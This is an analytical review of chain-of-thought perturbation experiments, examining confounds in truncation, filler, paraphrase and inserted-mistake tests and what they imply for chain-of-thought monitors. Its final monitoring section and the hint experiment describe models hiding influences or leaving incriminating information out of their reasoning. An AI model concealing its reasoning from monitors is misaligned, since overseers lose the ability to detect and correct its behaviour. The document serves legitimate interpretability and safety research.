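# Confounds in Chain-of-Thought Perturbation Experiments

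## What it means to edit a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer a question. AI companies now rely on the chain of thought to help check how their systems behave, but a model could write a plausible explanation and get its answer some other way. Researchers use perturbation experiments to test whether the model uses what it wrote. They delete, reword or falsify part of the chain of thought and record what happens to the answer.

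### How a model continues a text

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the question and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *q* is the question and *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, the model draws the next token from P(*x*ₜ | *q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁). The model writes its answer in the same way, after the reasoning, so the reasoning is always part of the input from which it computes the answer.

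That makes the reasoning available to the model, but it doesn't show that the model needs it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* when it does. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack, so a result that appears near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any calculation with enough sequential steps has to pass through it. But a model can do a short calculation, such as adding 5 and 3, in one pass through the layers, whatever it has written beforehand.

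Earlier models wrote a chain of thought mostly because a user asked them to think step by step. Today's reasoning models learn to write one through reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this training in effect searches for chains of thought that help the model reach a well-rewarded answer. This is reason to expect the text as a whole to be useful, though any given sentence may contribute nothing to the answer.

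Because the model works from the text, an experimenter can stop it partway, replace a sentence and let it continue. The model has no separate memory of the old sentence, since it computes everything it carries forward from the current text. Text that an experimenter places in the model's own turn is called a prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model reliably picked indie games when asked to choose between indie games and blockbusters. The experimenters started its reasoning with a passage praising blockbusters, broke off mid-sentence and let the model continue. They also tried prefilling the opening of the visible answer, and inventing a whole earlier reply in which the model had chosen blockbusters.

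Editing requires access to the reasoning. Anyone can edit the chain of thought of a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, but this is harder with commercial models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, says that Claude models return their reasoning to outside developers only in encrypted form. For closed models that don't accept a prefill in their reasoning, Wang and colleagues opened a mock reasoning block inside the visible response and filled that instead. This is a reasonable workaround, but text there may not affect the model the way its real reasoning does.

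### The usual edits

Five kinds of edit recur in this research.

| Edit | What the experimenter does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning off after a chosen step | To see whether the model can already give its final answer at that point |
| Deletion | Takes out a step and keeps the rest | To see whether that step makes a difference |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the reasoning but keeps its content | To see whether the exact wording carries information |
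| Filler | Puts empty text, such as rows of dots, in place of the reasoning | To see whether the extra computing time helps by itself |
| Inserted mistake | Makes a step false | To see whether the model follows what the step says |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early set of tests from Anthropic, used all of these except deleting single steps.

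"Inserted mistake" covers different kinds of edits. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed a number or an arithmetic operator in some problems. In others they added a sentence that confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, drew a misleading analogy or denied a factual premise. A model given a wrong number still has to work out what follows from it, but a model that goes along with a sentence declaring that the answer is clearly B may be deferring to the claim without reasoning from it.

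After editing the reasoning, the experimenter can either ask for an answer immediately or let the model finish reasoning first. Lanham and colleagues did both. In their truncation test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for the single most likely answer, which the model had to give without writing any more reasoning. When they inserted a mistake, they discarded everything after it and had the model rewrite the rest of the chain before asking for the answer.

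Whether the model has to answer at once or can finish its reasoning first affects what the result means. Asking at once measures what the model can do with the text as it stands, plus whatever it can compute without writing it out. Letting it finish gives it room to follow the error through or correct it. Jia and Mu prefer to have the model continue directly from the damaged step. They object to showing it a complete damaged chain and then asking for the answer in a new turn, because the new turn encourages the model to solve the problem again from the question. This is a reasonable concern, but a model that continues from the damaged step can also do this at any time, since the question is still in its context.

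### One sum, three responses

Jia and Mu illustrate their method with a simple sum. Someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the model's reasoning contains the correct step "5 + 3 = 8". The experimenter changes the purchase to 7 apples and the step to "5 + 7 = 12", deletes everything after that step, and lets the model continue.

The model might write that she has 8 apples in total, reaching the original answer without following or mentioning the error. This is silent bypass. Or it might write that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, and redo the sum to get 8. Jia and Mu call this self-correction; a shorter name is repair. Or it might write that she now has 12 apples, in which case the error has propagated to the answer.

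Two of these responses end in 8. An experimenter who records only the final answer can't tell them apart. Both raise the answer stability that many studies report, which is the share of edited cases in which the answer stays the same. But the model that repaired the step had to process its content and compare it with the question, while the model that bypassed the step may never have used it.

The continuation usually shows which of the two happened, but not always. In another of Jia and Mu's examples, the inserted step states that "not true" evaluates to true, and the model then uses the correct value without comment. It may have detected the false claim and silently overridden it, or it may have ignored it, and the text would look the same either way. The study's two human annotators labeled such cases as bypass.

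Error propagation can be hard to establish because a model can get a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the edit. Jia and Mu reduce this risk by using only questions that the model had answered correctly. An answer of 12 in the apple problem is then good evidence that the model followed the false step, because that step implies exactly 12. A wrong answer that doesn't match the inserted error is weaker evidence.

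### From the answer back to the text

The logic of these experiments is that the model was using the text if changing the text changes the answer, and wasn't if the answer stays the same. Jia and Mu state the second half outright, writing that when the model recovers the correct answer despite the edit, the written reasoning did not causally determine the output. Korbak and colleagues more cautiously suggest that if the answer rarely changes, the chain of thought could be more of a performance.

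Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question even without an edit. If *q* is the question, *c* is the original reasoning, *c*′ is the edited version and *a* is an answer, then the edit affects the answer when P(*a* | *q*, *c*) and P(*a* | *q*, *c*′) differ. Researchers can estimate both probabilities by resampling, which means letting the model write the rest of its reasoning many times from the same point and counting the answers. Without a comparison run on the unedited text, a single changed answer could be due to chance.

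The remaining doubts concern the edits themselves. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) provides terms for the most general one. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself, given what came before, and off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write it there. Sentences written by hand or by another model are off-policy. So are sentences that the same model wrote in a different context, because what matters is how likely the model is to write them at that point.

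The model may ignore or overwrite off-policy text because the text is so unfamiliar, in which case the experiment understates how much the model's own sentences matter. Wang and colleagues found that models can also drift back to their usual answer without reporting that the inserted text was foreign. When the model repairs a damaged step, its answer stays the same even though it has read the step and acted on it. Mistakes written by a script or another model may differ from the model's own, so its response to them may poorly predict how it responds to its own. The damaged step may also have been redundant, meaning that the model was using it but could get the same information elsewhere, such as from the question.

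### Dependence and faithfulness

If an experiment avoids all of these problems and shows that changing the written reasoning changes the answer, it has established that the answer depends on the reasoning, but not that the reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues take their definition of faithfulness from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, for whom a faithful explanation is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An answer can depend on a chain of thought that misrepresents how the model reached it, and a chain of thought can be accurate even if changing it would not change the answer.

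An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a model's answer can depend on a chain of thought that isn't faithful. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of that chain into a new prompt containing only the question and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, repeating this with one more sentence each time. The more of the chain they pasted in, the more often the model chose the hinted option, and the rise was usually gradual. The answer therefore depended on the text, which was the only way the hint could still affect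 it. But someone reading the text would have learned nothing about the hint that had shaped it. Since the researchers selected these cases by hand, the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

The apples example can also illustrate faithfulness without dependence. Suppose the model adds 5 and 3 internally, gets 8 and writes "5 + 3 = 8". The sentence accurately describes what it did. If an experimenter changes the sentence to "5 + 7 = 12", a model that can do the sum internally still answers 8, and the experiment records no dependence. Jia and Mu accept that a high rate of bypass is consistent with faithful reasoning in this sense. Unlike the case of the professor's hint, this example is hypothetical, and it would be hard to confirm by editing text. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way of seeing the model's internal process.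 Without one, an experimenter can't distinguish an accurate record of a calculation from a plausible one that the model made up afterward.

### What supervisors need to know

The distinction matters in practice because developers read chains of thought to catch misbehavior. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action or investigate. OpenAI tested these monitors and found that in almost every setting, reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than looking only at the model's actions and final outputs.

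How much we can trust a monitor depends partly on why the model writes its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks on which a model needs to think out loud and tasks on which it only tends to. If a dangerous task requires written reasoning, the model can't do it without leaving some trace in the text, though a human may not be able to interpret it. If the model only tends to write its reasoning down, the next round of training could remove that tendency. They list perturbation tests among the ways to measure whether the text matters to the output, but criticize existing faithfulness tests for not separating need from tendency.

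Each response to an inserted error has a different implication for a monitor. When errors propagate, Jia and Mu argue, the answer depends on the text, and a monitor can catch a bad step if it acts before the model has finished. When the model repairs an error, the monitor can check the repair. When the model bypasses the error, they conclude that the text is of no use to a monitor. That conclusion is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own point that bypass is compatible with faithful reasoning. Even if the answer doesn't depend on the chain of thought, the chain of thought can still accurately describe where the answer came from, which could be very useful to a monitor.

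These questions have become more pressing in 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on the technique is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Pachocki gives several causes, including that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and much smarter without written reasoning. An editing experiment could in principle detect the growth in unwritten reasoning, since answers would depend less on the text. However, it could easily miss a model that still depends on its text but has learned to leave out incriminating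 information.

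## Answer-change rates in the first truncation and mistake-insertion tests

Many later experiments take their edits, and often their scoring, from the study that Lanham and colleagues published in July 2023. The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including grade-school science, algebra word problems and logic questions from China's civil service exam. The assistant wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences per chain. It sampled tokens randomly at a temperature of 0.8, so both the wording and the conclusion could vary from one chain to the next.

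After each chain, the researchers asked the assistant for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave each option. They didn't sample the final answer from those probabilities, so randomness came from the reasoning, not the final choice.

Lanham and colleagues truncated chains and inserted mistakes mainly to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already settled. They say that each test can at most rule out one way of being unfaithful, and that none is conclusive evidence that a chain is faithful. They didn't know whether their list of failures was complete or how much weight each test deserved. They also warn that an assistant trained with human feedback may rely less on its own text than a model trained only to continue text plausibly.

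### The area over the curve

In the truncation test, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence, starting with an empty chain and ending with the full one, and asked for an answer each time. They plotted how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. The curve always ends at 100 percent, because the last point compares the full chain's answer with itself. If the curve starts high, the assistant would mostly have given the same answer without the reasoning.

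The study condenses each curve into the area over the curve, or AOC, which is the chance that a cut changes the answer, averaged over the possible cut points. If *m*(*f*) is the share of matching answers when the assistant is given only the first fraction *f* of the chain, then AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ *m*(*f*) d*f*. Suppose the answers from four-sentence chains match 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the time after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.80 under the curve and an AOC of 0.20. Lanham and colleagues averaged the scores for different chain lengths, weighting each length by how common it was.

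*CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning more faithful, still uses the score. It computes an area for each chain, averages the areas over 500 questions and counts a higher average as more faithful.

Lanham and colleagues calculated the same kind of score for inserted mistakes. Their results follow, along with the assistant's accuracy before and after it was allowed to reason.

| Task | Content | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Truncation AOC | Mistake AOC |
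|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68%, 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71%, 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 59%, 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82%, 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
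| ARC (Challenge) | Harder grade-school science | 88%, 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC (Easy) | Grade-school science | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three science tasks with the lowest truncation scores, the answer given with the full chain of thought differed from the answer given with none less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA the two differed more than 60 percent of the time, and the answer often didn't settle until the last two sentences of the chain. A high truncation score didn't mean that reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest score, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

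The scores broadly follow difficulty. The assistant answered 96 percent of the ARC (Easy) questions correctly without writing anything, so there were few answers left for its reasoning to change. Lanham and colleagues suspected this and compared models of different sizes. They used a simpler measure, equivalent to truncating the whole chain of thought, of how often the answer differs with and without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems with two to 16 numbers, answers changed less often as the models got larger and as the sums got easier.

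The study interprets this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning, but it is better evidence that they depend on their reasoning less. Even that interpretation has a problem, because Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) found in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that a version of the simpler measure, corrected for models' preference for certain answer letters, closely tracks accuracy (*R*² = 0.74).

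### How the mistakes got in

To insert a mistake, the researchers picked one sentence from a chain and showed it, with the question but without the rest of the chain, to a second model that was pretrained on text but not trained with human feedback. The prompt asked for a new version "with at least one mistake added" and gave three examples. In one, "If 1 bat = Rs 54, then 2 bats = Rs 108" becomes "If 1 bat = Rs 45, then 2 bats = Rs 80", which gets both the price and the doubling wrong. The second model could write at most 30 tokens.

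The assistant then rewrote the rest of the chain from the altered sentence before answering.

In one of their examples, 30 percent of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television set, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The assistant had to find the share of all Huhulians with at least four sets. It correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2 percent. The second model then changed the 24 percent to 20 percent. Continuing from there, the assistant calculated 20 percent of 30 percent as 6 percent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

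Lanham and colleagues say that when the assistant's result was missing from the list, it often chose the closest option, and they offer this as an example. But the option closest to 6 was 7.2, the original answer, not 4.67. If the assistant had chosen 7.2, the test would have recorded no change, even though the assistant had followed the error to a wrong result. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide error propagation, especially when the inserted error is small. An open-ended question would have let the assistant write 6 percent.

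### Failed mistakes and chance changes

The second model didn't always produce a mistake. Lanham and colleagues estimate from a qualitative check that it wrote a plausible one at least 80 percent of the time. In up to a fifth of cases, the new sentence may have been a harmless rewording or made little sense.

This lowers the measured rate of changed answers. Suppose a real mistake changes the answer with probability *a*, a failed one never does, and a share *q* of the mistakes are real. The measured rate is then *r* = *qa*, so *a* = *r*/*q*. With *q* = 0.8, *a* is 1.25 times *r*. Because the AOC is an average of such rates, the same correction applies to it if failures are equally common throughout the chain. AQuA's AOC would rise from 0.52 to 0.65 and ARC (Easy)'s from 0.07 to about 0.09. These are the largest increases the correction can produce if at least 80 percent of the mistakes were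 real, and the large differences between tasks remain.

Chance has the opposite effect, since the assistant would sometimes have reached a different answer with no mistake in the text. A control to measure this would keep the original sentence, discard what follows and let the assistant continue, as in the real test. Lanham and colleagues report no such control for inserted mistakes.

They do report something close to it for their paraphrase test. In an appendix, they compare that test's results with the rate at which two independent chains for the same question reach the same answer. For the test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the opening sentences of a chain, and the assistant wrote the rest. They didn't paraphrase the end of the chain because the assistant nearly always states its answer there, and a paraphrase would have repeated it. Accuracy stayed about the same on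 almost all tasks, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning didn't come from information hidden in the wording.

The mistake test could have included this baseline without more sampling, since there were already 100 chains for every question. The baseline would have been a fair comparison for mistakes near the beginning of a chain. It would overstate the role of chance for later mistakes, because most of the original chain remains and makes the assistant more likely to continue its earlier reasoning.

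Let *b* be the rate at which answers change with no mistake, and assume that a failed mistake has no effect beyond this. The measured rate is then *r* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and the effect of a real mistake beyond chance is *a* − *b* = (*r* − *b*)/*q*. On MMLU, *r* was 0.21. With *q* = 0.8, and with *b* set to 0.10 only for illustration, a real mistake would raise the rate of changed answers by about 0.14, a third less than the published score. At this value of *q*, the two errors cancel when *b* is a fifth of *r*, and the score overstates the effect of the mistakes when *b* is larger.

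It is hard to tell from the published figures how large *b* was, but accuracy sets an upper limit. On ARC (Easy), the assistant was right 96 percent of the time with reasoning. Two independent chains can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so they disagree at most 8 percent of the time. The true rate is probably lower, since a model tends to miss the same hard questions repeatedly. But the mistake score on this task was only 0.07, so chance could account for much of it. On AQuA, the assistant was wrong more than half the time, so accuracy sets no useful limit.

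The mistake score was higher than the truncation score on all eight tasks, by between 0.05 and 0.11. Some gap is expected, because a false sentence can push the assistant toward a wrong answer, while truncation only withholds text. But the mistake test also generates new reasoning, which adds chance variation that the truncation test doesn't have. Without the missing control, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

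### Rows of dots

For the filler test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the entire chain with repetitions of "...", ranging from none to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. If written reasoning helps only because the extra tokens give the model more computation, the dots should help too. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA as the filler got longer. The researchers conclude that models weren't using the extra computation for helpful reasoning that they left unstated.

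However, the researchers suggest that the drop may have occurred because long strings of dots are unlike the text the assistant was trained on. This could also explain why the dots produced no gain. A model might do useful hidden work while writing ordinary sentences but be unable to do it with a row of dots. The test therefore can't show what the assistant did with the tokens of a normal chain of thought, only that dots didn't help it.

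*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) similarly found no benefit from filler tokens for three other models of the time: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

Training can change this. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) taught a tiny model of 34 million parameters to decide whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of 12, models without intermediate tokens got 66 percent right, which is close to guessing, while models with dots got 100 percent right. The dots gave the model places to add up many pairs at once, and it could then look for a third string to complete each pair.

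But the model learned this only from a particular mixture of examples. Half had dots, and half had written reasoning that listed the sums of pairs, each independent of the others. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, using somewhat longer lists, the model did no better than without dots. Dots also didn't help when later steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning. This supports the view that the 2023 result reflected what models had learned to do with dots, rather than a limit on what they could do.

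Large models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 fairly easy competition math problems immediately, without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right without filler, 51 percent with the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the problem, and 50 percent with repeated dots, though much the same filler had no effect in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from the numbers. When Greenblatt announced the filler but left it out, accuracy was 45.8 percent, so the announcement alone explains little of the gain.

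This weakens the 2023 conclusion but does not overturn it. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it solved 90.6 percent of the same problems. Counting therefore improved its accuracy only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did.

The gains are much larger on some tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent, and they could read intermediate results from the model's internal activity at the filler positions. The accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, rose from 31 to 46 percent with its written reasoning turned off. Their prompts began with five solved examples that contained filler, so the model had already seen filler before the test problem. In simple addition problems that also required recalling a fact, scrambled filler sequences helped less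 than orderly ones.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain how filler affects accuracy, however. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication when the prompt contained no examples, but raised it after ten examples with the same filler, which fits the idea that the model needs to get used to the text. But the fillers that had helped most without examples became harmful after ten, which is hard to explain by familiarity. Further training with filler, whether by imitation or by reinforcement learning, produced no benefit that lasted into testing.

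Some of the gains from filler may have little to do with hidden reasoning. In one setting, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, so the model couldn't have been working on the problem at those positions. The filler still helped. The researchers suggest that it may have shifted the model's attention or the positions of other tokens.

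Filler can also sharply reduce accuracy. Greenblatt found that counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53.2 to 31.8 percent, although counting to 300 helped the same model on competition problems. In Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test, Qwen3.5-397B got about 90 percent right without filler and almost nothing right after lists of animals, fruits or colors. After these lists, it produced long outputs instead of short answers.

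### Edits as measures of faithfulness

Such failures matter because researchers also replace chains with filler dots and check whether the answer changes. *CASE* does this and treats a change as a sign of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) do the same in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replacing the whole chain with a single "...". They tested chains that another method had labeled unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had swayed the answer. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one. They counted the chains whose answers changed as faithful.

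Unfamiliar text can bias the two uses of the test in opposite directions. A model confused by dots seems to do no hidden computation when researchers look for a gain in accuracy, but seems to depend heavily on its reasoning when they look for changed answers. A single "..." should confuse a model less than hundreds of them, but researchers still can't tell from a changed answer whether the cause was the loss of the reasoning's content or the odd replacement.

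In an earlier study, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), the same two researchers, Zaman and Srivastava, tested whether edits of this kind can detect faithfulness at all. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for instance the first that Rihanna is a researcher and the second that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good measure should score the matching explanation higher, and random guessing would do so half the time.

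Zaman and Srivastava tested all four of the edits that Lanham and colleagues had used, and none beat chance on every task with both models. On questions like the one about Rihanna, the filler test favored the matching explanation 82 percent of the time with Qwen2.5-7B but only 28 percent with Gemma 2 9B. The truncation test favored it 75 and 42 percent of the time. The mistake-insertion test stayed between 40 and 60 percent on all tasks. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that truncation can leave incomplete or nonsensical text, and that a model may react to the odd text rather than to the missing reasoning.

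These figures come from small models and from explanations that the researchers constructed, and on some tasks the models may not have absorbed the false facts. They also come from a more sensitive version of each test, which measures how much the answer's probability changes. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, as the original tests did, the mistake-insertion test favored the matching explanation in 7 percent of the Rihanna-type cases with Qwen2.5-7B. Much of that drop comes from ties, which occur when neither edited explanation changes the answer and are counted as failures. Zaman and Srivastava recommend measures that avoid unfamiliar text, such as paraphrasing, which did better than chance in five of eight comparisons.

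## Transcript studies of how models respond to an inserted error

Lanham and colleagues checked whether an inserted mistake changed the model's answer, but not how the model reached an unchanged one. The model may have silently bypassed the mistake or openly corrected it, and only a bypass suggests that it ignored the text. Some later experiments don't distinguish between these either. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) began a reasoning model's chain of thought with an unhelpful passage, let the model continue, and measured recovery by comparing its performance with an undisturbed run. Determining how a model recovered requires reading what it wrote after the error.

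### Small errors, large errors and noise

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) read the transcripts by hand in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of math word problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K). For each model and problem set, they collected 300 valid chains of thought that ended in the right answer. They changed a number in each chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They also checked that the wrong number would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through, so a right answer meant the model had recovered from the error.

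Three undergraduates then classified each recovery as open or silent. A recovery was open if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the correct value right after the wrong one. It was silent if the correct value appeared later without explanation, or if the text after the error made no sense. Yee and colleagues call open recoveries faithful and silent ones unfaithful, but by faithful they mean that the text gives a valid argument for the conclusion, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Their open category also includes redoing a sum without comment, which Jia and Mu would call silent bypass rather than repair, so the rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

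In the first experiment, the researchers added either 1 or 101 to the same number. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems:

| Model | Size of error | All recoveries | Open | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
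| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, on all four problem sets. Answer stability therefore depends partly on how noticeable the edit is. An experimenter would conclude that Llama 3 mostly doesn't need its written reasoning after inserting only large errors, but would conclude the opposite after inserting only small ones. In the extra recoveries, GPT-4 acknowledged the error, while Claude 3 Opus almost never did and Llama 3 mostly didn't.

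The second experiment added noise by replacing ten random non-digit characters in the text before the wrong number, which left the logic of the reasoning intact. Recovery rose in all three models. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from 70 to 99 percent, while its open recoveries fell from 3 to 1 percent. But GPT-4's open recoveries rose from 52 to 69 percent, and its silent ones fell from 27 to 14 percent. The garbled characters carry no information about the correct number, so the noise must have changed how the models treated the text. This is good evidence that models are less likely to follow text when it looks odd, and that clumsy edits will make answers look more stable than careful edits will.

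The researchers also asked the models to notice and fix any mistakes. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Opus's open recoveries, in which it acknowledged the error, rose from 3 to 16 percent, but its total recoveries rose only from 70 to 77 percent. Much of the change was in how often the model mentioned the error rather than how often it recovered. A model's failure to mention an error may therefore partly reflect its writing habits.

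A third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied what the model could use to recover. A copied error misstates a number that has already appeared, so the model can look up the right one. A calculated error is a wrong result where it first appears, and a propagated error is a wrong result that the text then repeats. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95 percent of copied errors, 79 percent of calculated errors and 26 percent of propagated errors. Open recoveries became less common in the same order on every problem set. But silent recoveries were more common for propagated errors than for calculated ones on ASDiv (36 versus 23 percent) and SVAMP (41 versus 21 percent).

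In one transcript, the model corrected an inserted error but kept a result it had calculated from that error. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123 and repeated the wrong figure. The model used $123 to calculate Daisy's amount, which gave $173, but used the correct $125 for Samantha when it added up the three amounts, and got $398. The correct total is $400, and following the error throughout would have given $396.

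Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms drive open and silent recovery, because the two respond differently to the same changes. Their data do not establish this. Open recoveries, silent recoveries and failures must add up to 100 percent, and GPT-4 recovered openly from 81 percent of large errors, which left only 19 percent for the other two outcomes combined. A single process that detects errors, combined with a tendency to mention the more obvious ones, could produce GPT-4's results. The researchers also write that whatever raised one kind of recovery lowered the other, but in Llama 3 both rose with larger errors. Their results do show that the total recovery rate reveals little about which kind a model used. They also looked briefly at GPT-4's own mistakes and found some that resembled the inserted ones.

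### Three responses on three benchmarks

Yee and colleagues ran their third experiment on only one model because labeling by hand is laborious. In 2026, Jia and Mu used a language model to label the responses instead. They started from 7,691 correct chains of thought by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. They corrupted a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, cut off the rest and let the model continue, which gave them 21,238 labeled continuations. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K, the MMLU exam set and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

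| Model | Questions | Accuracy before editing | Silent bypass | Repair | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma | BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama | BBH | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
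| DeepSeek distill | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek distill | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek distill | BBH | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Gemma on GSM8K and the DeepSeek distill on MMLU propagated the inserted error at almost the same rate, 3.9 and 2.7 percent. But by these labels, Gemma almost never responded to the error, while the DeepSeek distill repaired it nearly half the time. If an experimenter had recorded only the answers, both models' answers would seem to depend equally little on their reasoning.

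In Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more on questions the models found harder. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and constrains the answer on hard ones. The DeepSeek distill doesn't fit this pattern well. Its errors propagated less on MMLU than on GSM8K and less overall than in the other two models, which Jia and Mu attribute to self-checking learned in reasoning training.

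Another possible explanation is that the model ignored the damaged step without checking anything, because it had an intact copy of the information. A model of this kind writes a long thinking section and then a shorter visible solution, and the experimenters edited the visible solution. If the thinking section stayed in context, as it normally would, the model could still read its original reasoning, including the answer. The model's accuracy was also far below its published level, at 38.5 percent on GSM8K against about 85 percent. Jia and Mu attribute this gap to always taking the most likely next token, whereas the published tests sampled at random.

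### Difficulty or the type of edit

The comparison between question sets has a complication. On GSM8K the experimenters changed numbers and operators, but on MMLU and BBH they inserted misleading sentences. GSM8K might therefore show little error propagation because the questions are easy or because numerical edits are weak. To separate the two, Jia and Mu inserted misleading sentences on GSM8K and changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks. Gemma's rates of error propagation were as follows:

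| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edits | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentences | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of edit propagated more on the harder task, where changing numbers was more than three times as effective as inserting sentences. On two other BBH tasks, about logic and counting, changing numbers was slightly less effective than inserting sentences, probably because the numerical edits had little to do with the task.

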